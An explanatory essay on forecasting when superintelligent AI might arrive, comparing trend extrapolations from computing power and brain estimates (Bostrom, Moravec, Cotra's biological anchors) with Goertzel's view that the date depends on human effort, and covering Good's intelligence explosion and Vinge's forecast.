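# When superintelligent AI could arrive: extrapolating technology trends, and the view that the date depends on human motivation and effort

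## Two ways to ask when superintelligence will arrive

A superintelligence is an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Researchers, forecasters and company heads have published predicted dates for its arrival that are decades apart. Many of them reach a date by measuring how fast computers or AI systems improve and calculating how long the improvement must continue. In a 2010 essay, Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who has worked on AI since the late 1980s, contrasted this usual "objective, extrapolative" approach with his own "subjective and psychological" one.

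On the extrapolative view, progress has followed fairly regular curves for a long time, whatever any single person decided, so a forecaster can estimate the year as an outside observer by extending the curves. On the psychological view, the date depends on how many people want superintelligence, think it possible and work for it, and the forecaster is one of the people whose efforts affect it. Goertzel thought ten years might be enough "if we really, really try".

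### What the dates are dates of

The definition of superintelligence above comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields, and left open what the intellect consists of and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they do much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

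Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at about human level, though definitions vary. Goertzel (2007) had in mind a system that can reflect on itself and can learn and adapt creatively, but this description doesn't include a test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by large language models, defines AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains.

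A long-running series of surveys of AI researchers uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. HLMI is more demanding than most versions of AGI, since it covers every task and includes a condition on cost. It can still fall short of superintelligence, because a machine could beat every worker by a narrow margin, so a date for HLMI cannot be used as a date for superintelligence. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans in all professions would exist two years after HLMI, and a 60% chance that it would exist thirty years after.

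The Singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human machines make technological change too fast or too strange to predict. Writers emphasize different parts of this definition. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the word, said in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) that the essential change was the development of creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans. The inventor Ray Kurzweil emphasized speed, describing in a 2006 conference announcement, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, a period of change so rapid and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". David Wood complains in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* that the word's different uses have different implications, which easily leads to confusion.

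The surveys show that the choice of target can move a date by decades. Besides the question about every task, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when every occupation would become fully automatable, again telling them to consider feasibility. In the newest round, which researchers answered in December 2024, the forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of all occupations becoming fully automatable by 2098, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The dates are 56 years apart even though the two questions look nearly the same, since an occupation consists largely of tasks.

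Sarma and colleagues discuss the similar gap in the 2023 round and attribute the occupations date partly to economic deployment, but the question's wording rules that out. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the cause. They note that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the question about all occupations followed several questions about particular jobs. If both questions refer to the same event, the gap is an effect of phrasing, and there is little reason to trust either year to the nearest decade.

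### What a timeline is

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when a specified kind of AI will exist. People often quote a single year, but a full forecast assigns a probability to each future year and the remainder to "never". Forecasters commonly summarise it by giving the years by which they put the chance at 10%, 50% (the median) and 90%.

These distributions are lopsided because the event cannot happen before today but could happen very late or never. Answers from a group of people can be lopsided in the same way. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) let respondents choose any year from 2012 to 5000, or "never". Among respondents from the AGI research community, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, but the mean was 2073 because a few very late answers raised it and there were no very early answers to offset them.

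In a single person's forecast, the lopsidedness makes the median later than the most likely year. Suppose that in 2026 someone's forecast for AGI follows a gamma distribution, which has a hump and a long right-hand tail. Grace and colleagues fitted the same type of curve to each respondent's answers. With a shape of 2 and a scale of ten years, the probability density *t* years from now is (*t*/100) × e^(−*t*/10). The curve peaks at *t* = 10, so the most likely year is 2036, but the chance that AGI has arrived by then is only 1 − 2/e, or about 26%. The median falls in about 2043, the 10% point in 2031 and the 90% point in 2065. The chance that AGI arrives in the most likely year itself is less than 4%. The forecaster could honestly put 2031, 2036 or 2043 in a headline, and each date would give readers a different impression of the same forecast.

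Published forecasts cover a similarly wide range of dates. Taken together, respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so people can cite the survey in support of either date.

A bare date is even less informative when it comes without a definition. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score this a year later, since Benaich did not define AGI. Lee compares it with the median of 2050 from an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel's definition requires AGI to outperform a top-decile expert at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The two dates may not conflict, because a person could expect something that many would call AGI in 2027 and the panel's version in 2050.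 However, Sarma and colleagues find that definitions explain only part of the disagreement in the field. People in the same organisations who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

Extrapolation usually starts from a quantity that grows exponentially, meaning that it grows by the same factor over equal periods of time. If the quantity doubles every *T* years (its doubling time), it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* years.

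Bostrom extrapolated the growth of computing speed. Moore's law is usually stated as a doubling every eighteen months, though data from the 1990s suggested twelve. At twelve months, speed would double ten times in ten years, a roughly thousandfold increase (2^10 = 1,024). At eighteen months, it would double about 6.7 times, a roughly hundredfold increase.

To get a date, the forecaster divides the level that the event requires by today's level, counts the doublings needed to close that gap, and multiplies that number by the doubling time. A thousandfold gap closes in ten years at the faster rate and in fifteen at the slower one. Underestimating the required level by a factor of ten makes the forecast too early by only 3.3 doublings, or between three and five years. The error is much larger if growth stops or if the quantity turns out to have little to do with the event.

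Bostrom was cautious about the first of these, and thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. Past that point, he wrote, a forecaster has to study what is physically feasible, and such studies show at best "what will happen given that people want it to happen", not when it will happen. One of the best-known extrapolations therefore already included an assumption about what people want, which Bostrom stated but did not pursue.

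### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

An unconditional forecast gives the probability of an event across all the ways the world might go, including wars, recessions, bans and crash programmes, each weighted by its likelihood. A conditional forecast gives the probability of the event if some stated condition holds. "There is an even chance of AGI by 2045" is unconditional. "There is an even chance of AGI within ten years if governments pay for a very large effort" is conditional, and a person can believe it even if they expect no such effort.

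Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of AGI within ten years is 60% with a very large effort and 10% without one, and that the chance of such an effort is 20%. The unconditional probability is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, or 20%. Goertzel's claim is about the 60%, the chance if the effort is made, but someone asked "Will we have AGI in ten years?" should answer 20%. Two people can therefore give different figures while agreeing on every probability.

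Many published forecasts are conditional, but people who quote them leave out the conditions. Müller and Bostrom, and later Grace and colleagues, asked respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. The panel's median of 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Vinge asked his audience in 2005 to assume a few more decades of exponential improvement in computation.

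For 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year "if they chose to", and told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. This is a sensible way to get a purely technical estimate, but it leaves out human motivation, which Goertzel thought decisive.

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts should bring such conditions back and state them openly. A government that knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still can't tell whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. They therefore want forecasters to ask how timelines would change under different levels of investment or different diplomatic choices.

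### The talk, the essay and the book

Goertzel first made his argument in a video talk for TransVision 2006, held at the University of Helsinki from 17 to 19 August. The conference was part of the transhumanist movement, which favours using technology to enhance human abilities. His biography on the conference's *Speakers* page describes him as founder and chief executive of two software firms, Biomind and Novamente, and as head of a team developing and commercialising AGI technology. He therefore had a professional stake in the idea that more effort would produce results.

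Goertzel repeated the talk at later Singularity Summits, with fewer years left each time. The 2007 version was titled "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity—If We Really, Really Try", according to the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. (His essay dates the original talk to 2007, a year late, and he may have confused it with this version.) The New Atlantis (2009) reported that at the 2009 summit he recalled his 2006 figure of ten years and told the audience that seven were left. He added that the ten years had assumed a real effort, and ended by asking for money and C++ programmers.

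Ten years from 2006, nine from 2007 and seven from 2009 all end in 2016, as they would in a countdown to a fixed date. In a conditional forecast, the ten years start only when the effort starts, so the figure stays at ten until someone begins. Goertzel revised the talk after the financial crisis of 2008 and wrote the essay in 2010, where the figure is ten again, which fits the conditional reading better. The year 2016 passed without a Singularity, which refutes the countdown, but it refutes the conditional claim only if the effort he had in mind actually took place.

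The essay reached most readers in December 2014, when an excerpt appeared online and Humanity+ Press published the book *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*. In *Happy Newtonmas fellow humans…*, Goertzel describes the book as a collection of essays from 2008 to 2011, most with new introductions that cover events up to late 2014.

### Where the ten years come from

The "ten years" in the title of Goertzel's essay comes from his argument about effort. Readers can easily mistake it for the result of extending the technology trends he also discusses, but extending them leads to Kurzweil's date of 2045, thirty-five years after Goertzel was writing, or to the looser conclusion that the Singularity will come "much faster than most people think".

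Other forecasters of the time who reasoned from technological progress did not firmly predict superintelligence in ten years either. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) stood by his 1993 statement that he would be surprised if a Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, a range that still allowed for a wait of twenty years.

Different evidence would count against each figure. A long stall in computer hardware would push back the 2045 date but weaken the ten-year claim much less, because that claim rests on what a determined effort could achieve. If a huge, well-run programme failed after ten years, that would damage Goertzel's claim but might not change the extrapolated trends.

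In the 2020s, extrapolating trends began to give early dates even without assuming greater effort. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, based on four drivers of AI progress continuing to work. Eighteen months later, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) judged that the capabilities he had projected for the end of 2026 by continuing the trend were too modest. He was assessing his own forecast, and only its interim progress, so the 2030 date remains unsettled.

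Forecasts based on technology trends still depend on human effort. The models that Sarma and colleagues call compute-centric extend trends in hardware investment as well as processing power. People invest because they want the result and think it is possible, so an early date from such a model already includes a forecast of how hard they will try.

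## Estimating the date from computing power and the human brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), and Bostrom, in his paper of the same year, used the human brain to set the level of computing power that AI would need. They then extended the growth of computing to find the year in which machines would reach that level. Kurzweil argued in a similar way, with curves that covered technology more widely. The argument has four premises:

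1. The human brain performs about *N* operations per second (ops).
2. Computing power will keep growing at its recent rate, so computers will reach *N* ops in year *Y*.
3. Once researchers have computers that fast, they will write or train suitable software within a limited number of years.
4. Once AI reaches human level, superintelligence will follow soon afterwards.

If all four premises are true, human-level AI arrives not long after *Y*, and superintelligence not long after that. The date looks precise because of the numbers in the first two premises. But whether fast hardware leads to AI at all depends on the third, for which Bostrom could offer only what he called "a wild guess".

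### Two estimates of the brain's speed

Bostrom multiplied four figures. The brain contains about 10^11 neurons (nerve cells). Each has about 5 × 10^3 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. A synapse passes on about 10^2 signals per second, and each signal carries about 5 bits of information. The product is

10^11 × (5 × 10^3) × 10^2 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17,

which Bostrom gave as 10^17 ops. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise, so the brain sends much of its information many times over. He also considered that the exact timing of signals might matter, which would multiply the figure by ten. He left the figure alone because his other inputs seemed too high.

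Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, whose job programmers had already reproduced. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10^9 × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second.

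Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, which is 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov's brain worked on chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which would explain why the two players were so evenly matched. The check is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. An efficiency of 1/3,000 would have fitted an estimate a hundred times higher equally well.

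The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand because they describe different programs. A computer running at 10^17 ops simulates every neuron, while one running at 10^14 has only about 1,000 operations per second for each. Moravec thought this was too few to simulate a neuron, so the program has to reproduce the combined work of groups of about a thousand neurons. Bostrom saw no reason to think the retina was more redundant than the cortex, where most higher thinking happens, so he took the lower figure seriously. But nobody in 1998 knew enough about the cortex to write such an efficient program. If researchers could learn how only by first simulating a whole brain, he noted, the more efficient method would become available after human-level AI existed.

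### From the brain's speed to a year

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 ops. Reaching Moravec's estimate from there takes about 6.1 doublings (log2(10^14 ÷ (1.5 × 10^12))), and reaching Bostrom's takes about 16. The table gives the resulting dates, to the nearest new year, for the two doubling times Bostrom used.

| Target (ops) | Doublings needed | Date at 12 months per doubling | Date at 18 months per doubling | Years that Bostrom stated |
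|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 and 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | 2015 and 2024 |

Bostrom's dates for 10^17 are one or two years later than that figure implies, but they match the unrounded product, 2.5 × 10^17, so he probably used that. His date of 2008 is a year later than the calculation gives, for no obvious reason. These differences are small compared with the gap between the two brain estimates, which is ten doublings, or ten to fifteen years.

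Neither Bostrom nor Moravec expected AI researchers to get the first machine that was fast enough. Bostrom allowed up to another decade for them to get one, depending on funding. Moravec asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer "to develop one ersatz-human, when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their hardware cost about $1,000, and expected cheap enough computers in the 2020s.

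### What the supercomputer records show

The TOP500 project ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year. IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10^14 calculations per second in TOP500's *June 2005* list, with 1.368 × 10^14. Summit led the *June 2018* list with 1.223 × 10^17. It was the first machine above 10^17, according to ServerWatch's *Top500 Supercomputer List Crowns New U.S. Champ* (2018), and the previous leader had reached 0.93 × 10^17. Both dates fall inside the ranges Bostrom had given twenty years earlier. From his starting figure to Summit, speed doubled about every fifteen months, halfway between his two rates.

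The comparison is loose because the units differ and have no fixed conversion rate. TOP500 measures how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer performs while solving a large set of linear equations. These operations are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers with many digits. Bostrom's figure for the brain counts bits that pass between neurons, and Moravec's counts instructions in efficient vision programs.

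Even a single machine's speed depends on the measure and the task. TOP500 recorded a theoretical peak of 183.5 trillion operations per second for BlueGene/L, about a third more than it achieved in the test. Deep Blue's chess chips were worth 3 million MIPS (million instructions per second) at chess, but Moravec put its general-purpose power at only 1,000 MIPS. Journalists ignored such differences. When BlueGene/L reached 280.6 trillion in TOP500's *November 2005* list, eWeek reported in *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* that it ran nearly three times as fast as the average human brain. One gets this figure by treating Moravec's 10^14 as a measured fact and an instruction as equal to a floating-point operation.

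Still, a tenfold error in the conversion would move the dates by only three to five years, so the hardware forecast was roughly right, but human-level AI did not follow. Bostrom noted in an October 2005 postscript that a computer had exceeded Moravec's estimate and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred, and in March 2008 he still knew of none.

Bostrom allows a decade for AI researchers to get the hardware, which extends the forecast based on 10^14 to 2018 at the latest, and it had failed by then. The forecast based on 10^17 extends to between 2025 and 2034, so it has not failed yet.

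A lack of hardware no longer explains the delay, at least for rich laboratories. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the speed of a V100 graphics chip as about 10^14 FLOP/s and its price that year as about $10,000. A thousand of these chips would cost about $10 million and could in theory perform 10^17 FLOP/s. If hardware of that speed was not enough, either the brain estimates were too low or the software was missing.

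### How uncertain the brain estimates are

Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared several ways of estimating how much computing power would match the human brain. Bostrom's calculation resembles what Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. Moravec's uses the functional method, which scales up from a brain region whose job a computer can already do. Another method sets an upper limit based on the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that computation physically requires.

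Carlsmith found mechanistic estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He gave less weight to estimates based on the retina, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and partly because it is unclear how much computation a full copy of it would take. He thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, and saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus.

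The gap from 10^15 to 10^21 is about twenty doublings, or twenty to thirty years at Bostrom's rates. So even if computing grew regularly, a forecaster who accepts Carlsmith's uncertainty could not estimate *Y* to within a decade. Bostrom's supposed upper bound also depended on how much detail a simulation includes. In his 2005 postscript he described Blue Brain, a project to model a small column of brain tissue with realistic neurons. Simulating a whole brain in that detail would take about 2 × 10^19 ops, a hundred times his original figure.

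These numbers are also estimates of how much computing power would be enough, which may be more than AI needs, since the most efficient program for a task need not work like a brain. But a computer with enough FLOP/s can still fail because it has too little memory or moves data too slowly. Bostrom considered memory and concluded that processing speed would be the tighter limit. Carlsmith reports that, in practice, something other than FLOP/s often limits AI and brain modelling.

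### Growth beyond Bostrom's limit

Bostrom trusted Moore's law to hold for fifteen years, until about 2012. His dates for 10^14 fall within that period, but both of his dates for 10^17 fall after it, so they depended on an extrapolation he had warned against. He expected chipmakers to reach the physical limit of the silicon technology of the time in about 2007, though he listed several ways around it, such as finer light sources, stacked layers and new materials. Moravec was less worried. He recalled that engineers had written many articles in the mid-1970s warning that chips could not shrink much further, and that the industry had then solved each of the problems they listed.

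Supercomputer speed records kept rising after 2012, but this is only partly evidence that chips improved. BlueGene/L, for example, doubled its speed in the second half of 2005 because its builders doubled the size of the machine. In a 2000 postscript, Bostrom had already suggested reading Moore's law as a claim about how much computing power a fixed sum of money buys, since that amount and the speed of individual processors might grow at different rates.

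Some of the growth that Bostrom extrapolated came from governments' willingness to pay for bigger machines, as a rough comparison of prices shows. In the late 1990s the US government ordered a machine capable of 3 × 10^12 operations per second for $94 million. Japan's Fugaku, which Carlsmith lists at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, cost about $1 billion, including the development of its technology. Fugaku was about seventeen doublings faster, and its higher price, without adjusting for inflation, can account for three or four of them.

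Bostrom quotes Moravec's account of how AI researchers' computing power stayed at roughly one million instructions per second for decades, because their budgets shrank about as quickly as computing became cheaper. They used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Bostrom thought this explained why AI had stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s, so the stagnation was no argument against progress on faster machines. But if funding can limit researchers' computing power for decades, a chart of the best available hardware is not enough to predict when AI will arrive.

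### Where the software was to come from

Bostrom proposed to reach human-level intelligence by building an artificial neural network, a program made of simple connected units, and letting it learn much as a child does. This would take a good learning rule, a suitable initial structure for the network, and plenty of sensory input, which cameras, microphones and robot limbs could already supply. He did not expect programmers to write human-level intelligence by hand, and he had little hope for projects such as CYC, whose staff had been typing facts and rules into a computer for more than a decade.

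The initial structure was the harder problem. If evolution had built a separate complicated circuit for every mental skill, researchers would have to discover and copy them all. Bostrom argued that much of the cortex seems to be general learning tissue that specialises through experience. When experimenters redirected visual signals into a newborn ferret's hearing region, it became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. There are exceptions, such as the hippocampus, whose work no other region can take over. Human intelligence also evolved fairly quickly, which left little time for many elaborate new circuits to develop.

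From this Bostrom concluded that AI researchers might need only a few basic principles from neuroscience, and guessed that they would have them in about fifteen years, by 2012. The evidence about ferrets and blind readers supports the claim that a general learning method exists, but doesn't show how long people will take to find it. Bostrom based the fifteen years on his impression of how quickly neuroscience was moving.

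Moravec relied more on experience with robots. Vision programs could track a white line on computers running one million instructions per second, and could follow roads on computers a hundred times faster. Programs for reading print and recognising speech had also improved along with hardware, and had increasingly learned from examples. He inferred that AI improves at about the same rate as the computers available to its researchers.

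Later developments partly supported both men. Large neural networks that learn from data became the main route to more capable AI, as Bostrom had hoped. But they learn through backpropagation, a method that adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors. Bostrom had dismissed it as unrealistic for a brain and poor at training networks of more than a few thousand neurons. With far more computing power, backpropagation produced much of the progress that he had expected from neuroscience.

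### From human level to superintelligence

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect superintelligence soon after human-level AI. AI systems could help to build better AI systems. Faster processors would also speed up an AI even without new software. If hardware doubles in speed every eighteen months, a human-level AI would think about ten times as fast after five years. Bostrom called a mind with human abilities but much greater speed a "weak superintelligence". Developers could also copy a skill from one AI to another without repeating the training, which people cannot do with brains. Bostrom also expected funding to rise steeply once AI reached human level.

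The argument from speed assumes that the first human-level AI runs at about human speed, on hardware that continues to improve. Speed alone does not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so the argument also relies on AI systems improving one another or learning from one another. Bostrom did not calculate how long that would take.

### From running a brain to training a model

The older calculations estimated how much computing a finished mind would use. Developers also have to train neural networks, which takes far more computing. Carlsmith notes that ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 operations to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23. A computer running at Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, 10^14 operations per second, would have needed more than thirty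 years to train it. Moravec had foreseen part of this in 1998, when he suggested that supercomputers at a factory would do the training and that manufacturers would copy the results into cheaper robots.

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative AI". Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, described this as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which would probably require roughly human intelligence. The method became known as "biological anchors" because it estimates the necessary computation from biology.

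Cotra's calculation starts with Carlsmith's estimate of the human brain's computing power. She assumed that a transformative model would need to be about ten times as large as a brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient. She then estimated how much computation it would take to train a model of that size with the techniques of 2020. That requirement falls each year as researchers find better algorithms, while the amount of computation a developer can afford rises as computing gets cheaper and companies spend more. The forecast date is the year in which a developer can first afford the required computation.

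The computation needed for training depends on how many attempts a model must make and how long each one takes. Suppose a model uses roughly 10^16 operations for each second it runs and needs roughly 2 × 10^13 attempts. If each attempt takes one second, training takes 2 × 10^29 operations, about two million times as many as GPT-3. If each attempt takes an hour, training takes 3,600 times as many operations as that. Karnofsky writes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that reviewers found this part of the report the most contentious. Long tasks may break down into short ones. For example, a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay one sentence at a time, without being trained on millions of whole essays.

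Cotra used several anchors. Some assumed a brain-sized model and tasks of different lengths, and the most extreme used all the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed during evolution. According to Epoch AI, she spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all much too low.

The result was a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Karnofsky's summary gave a 50% probability by 2055 and 80% by 2100. He explained that the dates were so late because, at the prices of the time, training a model ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take days or longer would have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

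Cotra assumed that computing power is the main obstacle, so her date is the year in which someone could pay for the training. Karnofsky pointed out that developers might still find no way for a model to practise the most important tasks often enough. He also thought AI could come earlier, for reasons such as more efficient training methods, and that Cotra's date was more likely to be too late than too early.

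Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to about 2040. Her main reason was that she was now forecasting a less capable system. She had earlier pictured AI that could do almost any remote job, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because such a system would speed up later progress and might be able to learn the work from short tasks.

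Cotra's report assumed that a model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) would need about six times as much training data. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the best use of computing power was to increase the data tenfold as well. Readers discussing *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* disagreed about what this implied. A model as large as a brain would now take more computing power to train, but one commenter argued that it might not have to be that large, because developers can give a small model as much data as they can find, while a brain would need a longer life to get more.

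### What the retrospectives found

In 2025 John Crox compared the model's assumptions with measured trends. He mainly used Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which added the effect of AI speeding up its own development and so moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander discussed Crox's results in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computing power, meaning the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, to grow 3.6-fold each year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

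Most of the error came from algorithms, which Cotra assumed would become about 30% more efficient per year. The measured figure was about 200%. Her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, although she did not account for companies training each model for longer. Her main source on algorithms was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every sixteen months. She lengthened the halving time to about two and a half years because she expected progress on a narrow, well-defined test to be faster than progress towards transformative AI. Later research found instead that efficiency grew faster on hard tasks, and that researchers had already made most of the easy improvements on simple ones. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input.

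An error in the growth rate matters so much because growth compounds. Alexander describes the gap the model has to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold growth per year, but less than twelve at 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date by less than two years at either rate.

Alexander thinks the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and keeping only the most plausible ones barely changes the forecast. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the computing power AGI requires is the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It adds that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had praised her model, replaced its biological estimates with his own.

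The critic has a point. Crox could measure how quickly effective computing power grew, but nobody can measure how much of it AGI requires until someone has built it, and the true amount could differ from the estimate by many factors of ten. Alexander observes that the corrected date of 2030 matches current opinion, but this is only weak support, since people who follow AI may have formed their opinions from the same trends.

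The model's range of likely dates was also too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the one Alexander considers the current median forecast in 2026. He credits Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, with recognising early that this happened because Cotra had entered single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the time computing prices take to halve, when she should have given each a range.

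Another critic, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, objected that a forecast based on existing methods ignores people's efforts to replace them when they are slow. He argued that if deep learning would take until the 2050s to succeed, researchers would look hard for something better and would probably find it before then. According to Alexander, no replacement had appeared by early 2026 because deep learning had advanced faster than Cotra expected. The objection would apply again if progress slowed.

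In 1998, Bostrom presented "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. That period ends in 2033, so the forecast is still open. He clarified in 2008 that he had meant to present one side of the argument. All things considered, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

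## Extrapolating the pace of technological change

Bostrom and Moravec extrapolated one trend, the growth of computing power. In his 2010 essay, Goertzel attributed a broader argument to Vinge and Kurzweil, who extrapolated the pace of technological change as a whole. Their forecast can therefore still hold if a single technology stalls. In this argument, change speeds up because each innovation gives people better tools for making the next one. Machines smarter than people would be an extreme case of such tools, because they could take over the inventing.

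### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that smarter machines would speed up progress goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
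4. Those machines could design better ones still, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".
5. Human intelligence would fall far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The third step is plausible. People designed the first such machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to improve on their work unless no better design exists. The fourth step needs more support, because Good did not show how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design its successor. If each new machine works twice as fast as the one that designed it, the next design takes six months and the one after that three, so any number of generations fits into two years. But if each improvement is half as large as the one before,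 their total never exceeds twice the first, and intelligence levels off.

Yudkowsky believes an intelligence explosion is likely. In *New report*, which announces his paper on the subject, he calls the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve minds or computers. According to a blog series from CITP, Princeton University's centre for information technology policy, steady exponential growth would not be enough for an explosion. A savings account that pays 1% interest, for example, grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich.

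Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but the five steps describe what would follow from such a machine, not when it would arrive. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky accepts the steps but rejects using hardware trends to predict when AI will arrive, calling Moore's law "a red herring".

### Vinge's forecast

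Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, combined Good's argument with a hardware trend. He listed four possible sources of greater-than-human intelligence: computers, large computer networks together with their users, close links between individual people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so he expected such intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for thirty years, so Vinge gave a fixed range of 2005 to 2030 to keep his own date from moving.

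The thirty years ended in March 2023 without any event that clearly fits his description. The later limit, 2030, has not passed. The forecast is hard to score because his third source counts a person working closely with a computer. Even in 1993 he thought that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test.

Vinge also considered how the forecast might fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, AI might never arrive. Engineers would then be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s. The supercomputer records show that hardware kept improving after that.

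In comments from 2003, published in *Technological Singularity* (2013), Vernor Vinge gave what he then considered the strongest argument against a Singularity, which is that people might have fast enough hardware but fail to organise it into a superhuman mind. He half-jokingly proposed a law under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Every thousandfold improvement in hardware would then improve software by the same amount, so exponential progress in chips would produce only steady progress in AI.

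Vinge thought the date depended little on whether people wanted a Singularity. He argued that automation's economic and military advantages are so large that a government that forbids it only ensures someone else gets it first. He called the Singularity "an inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible. He therefore included human motivation in his forecast but, unlike Goertzel, treated it as constant.

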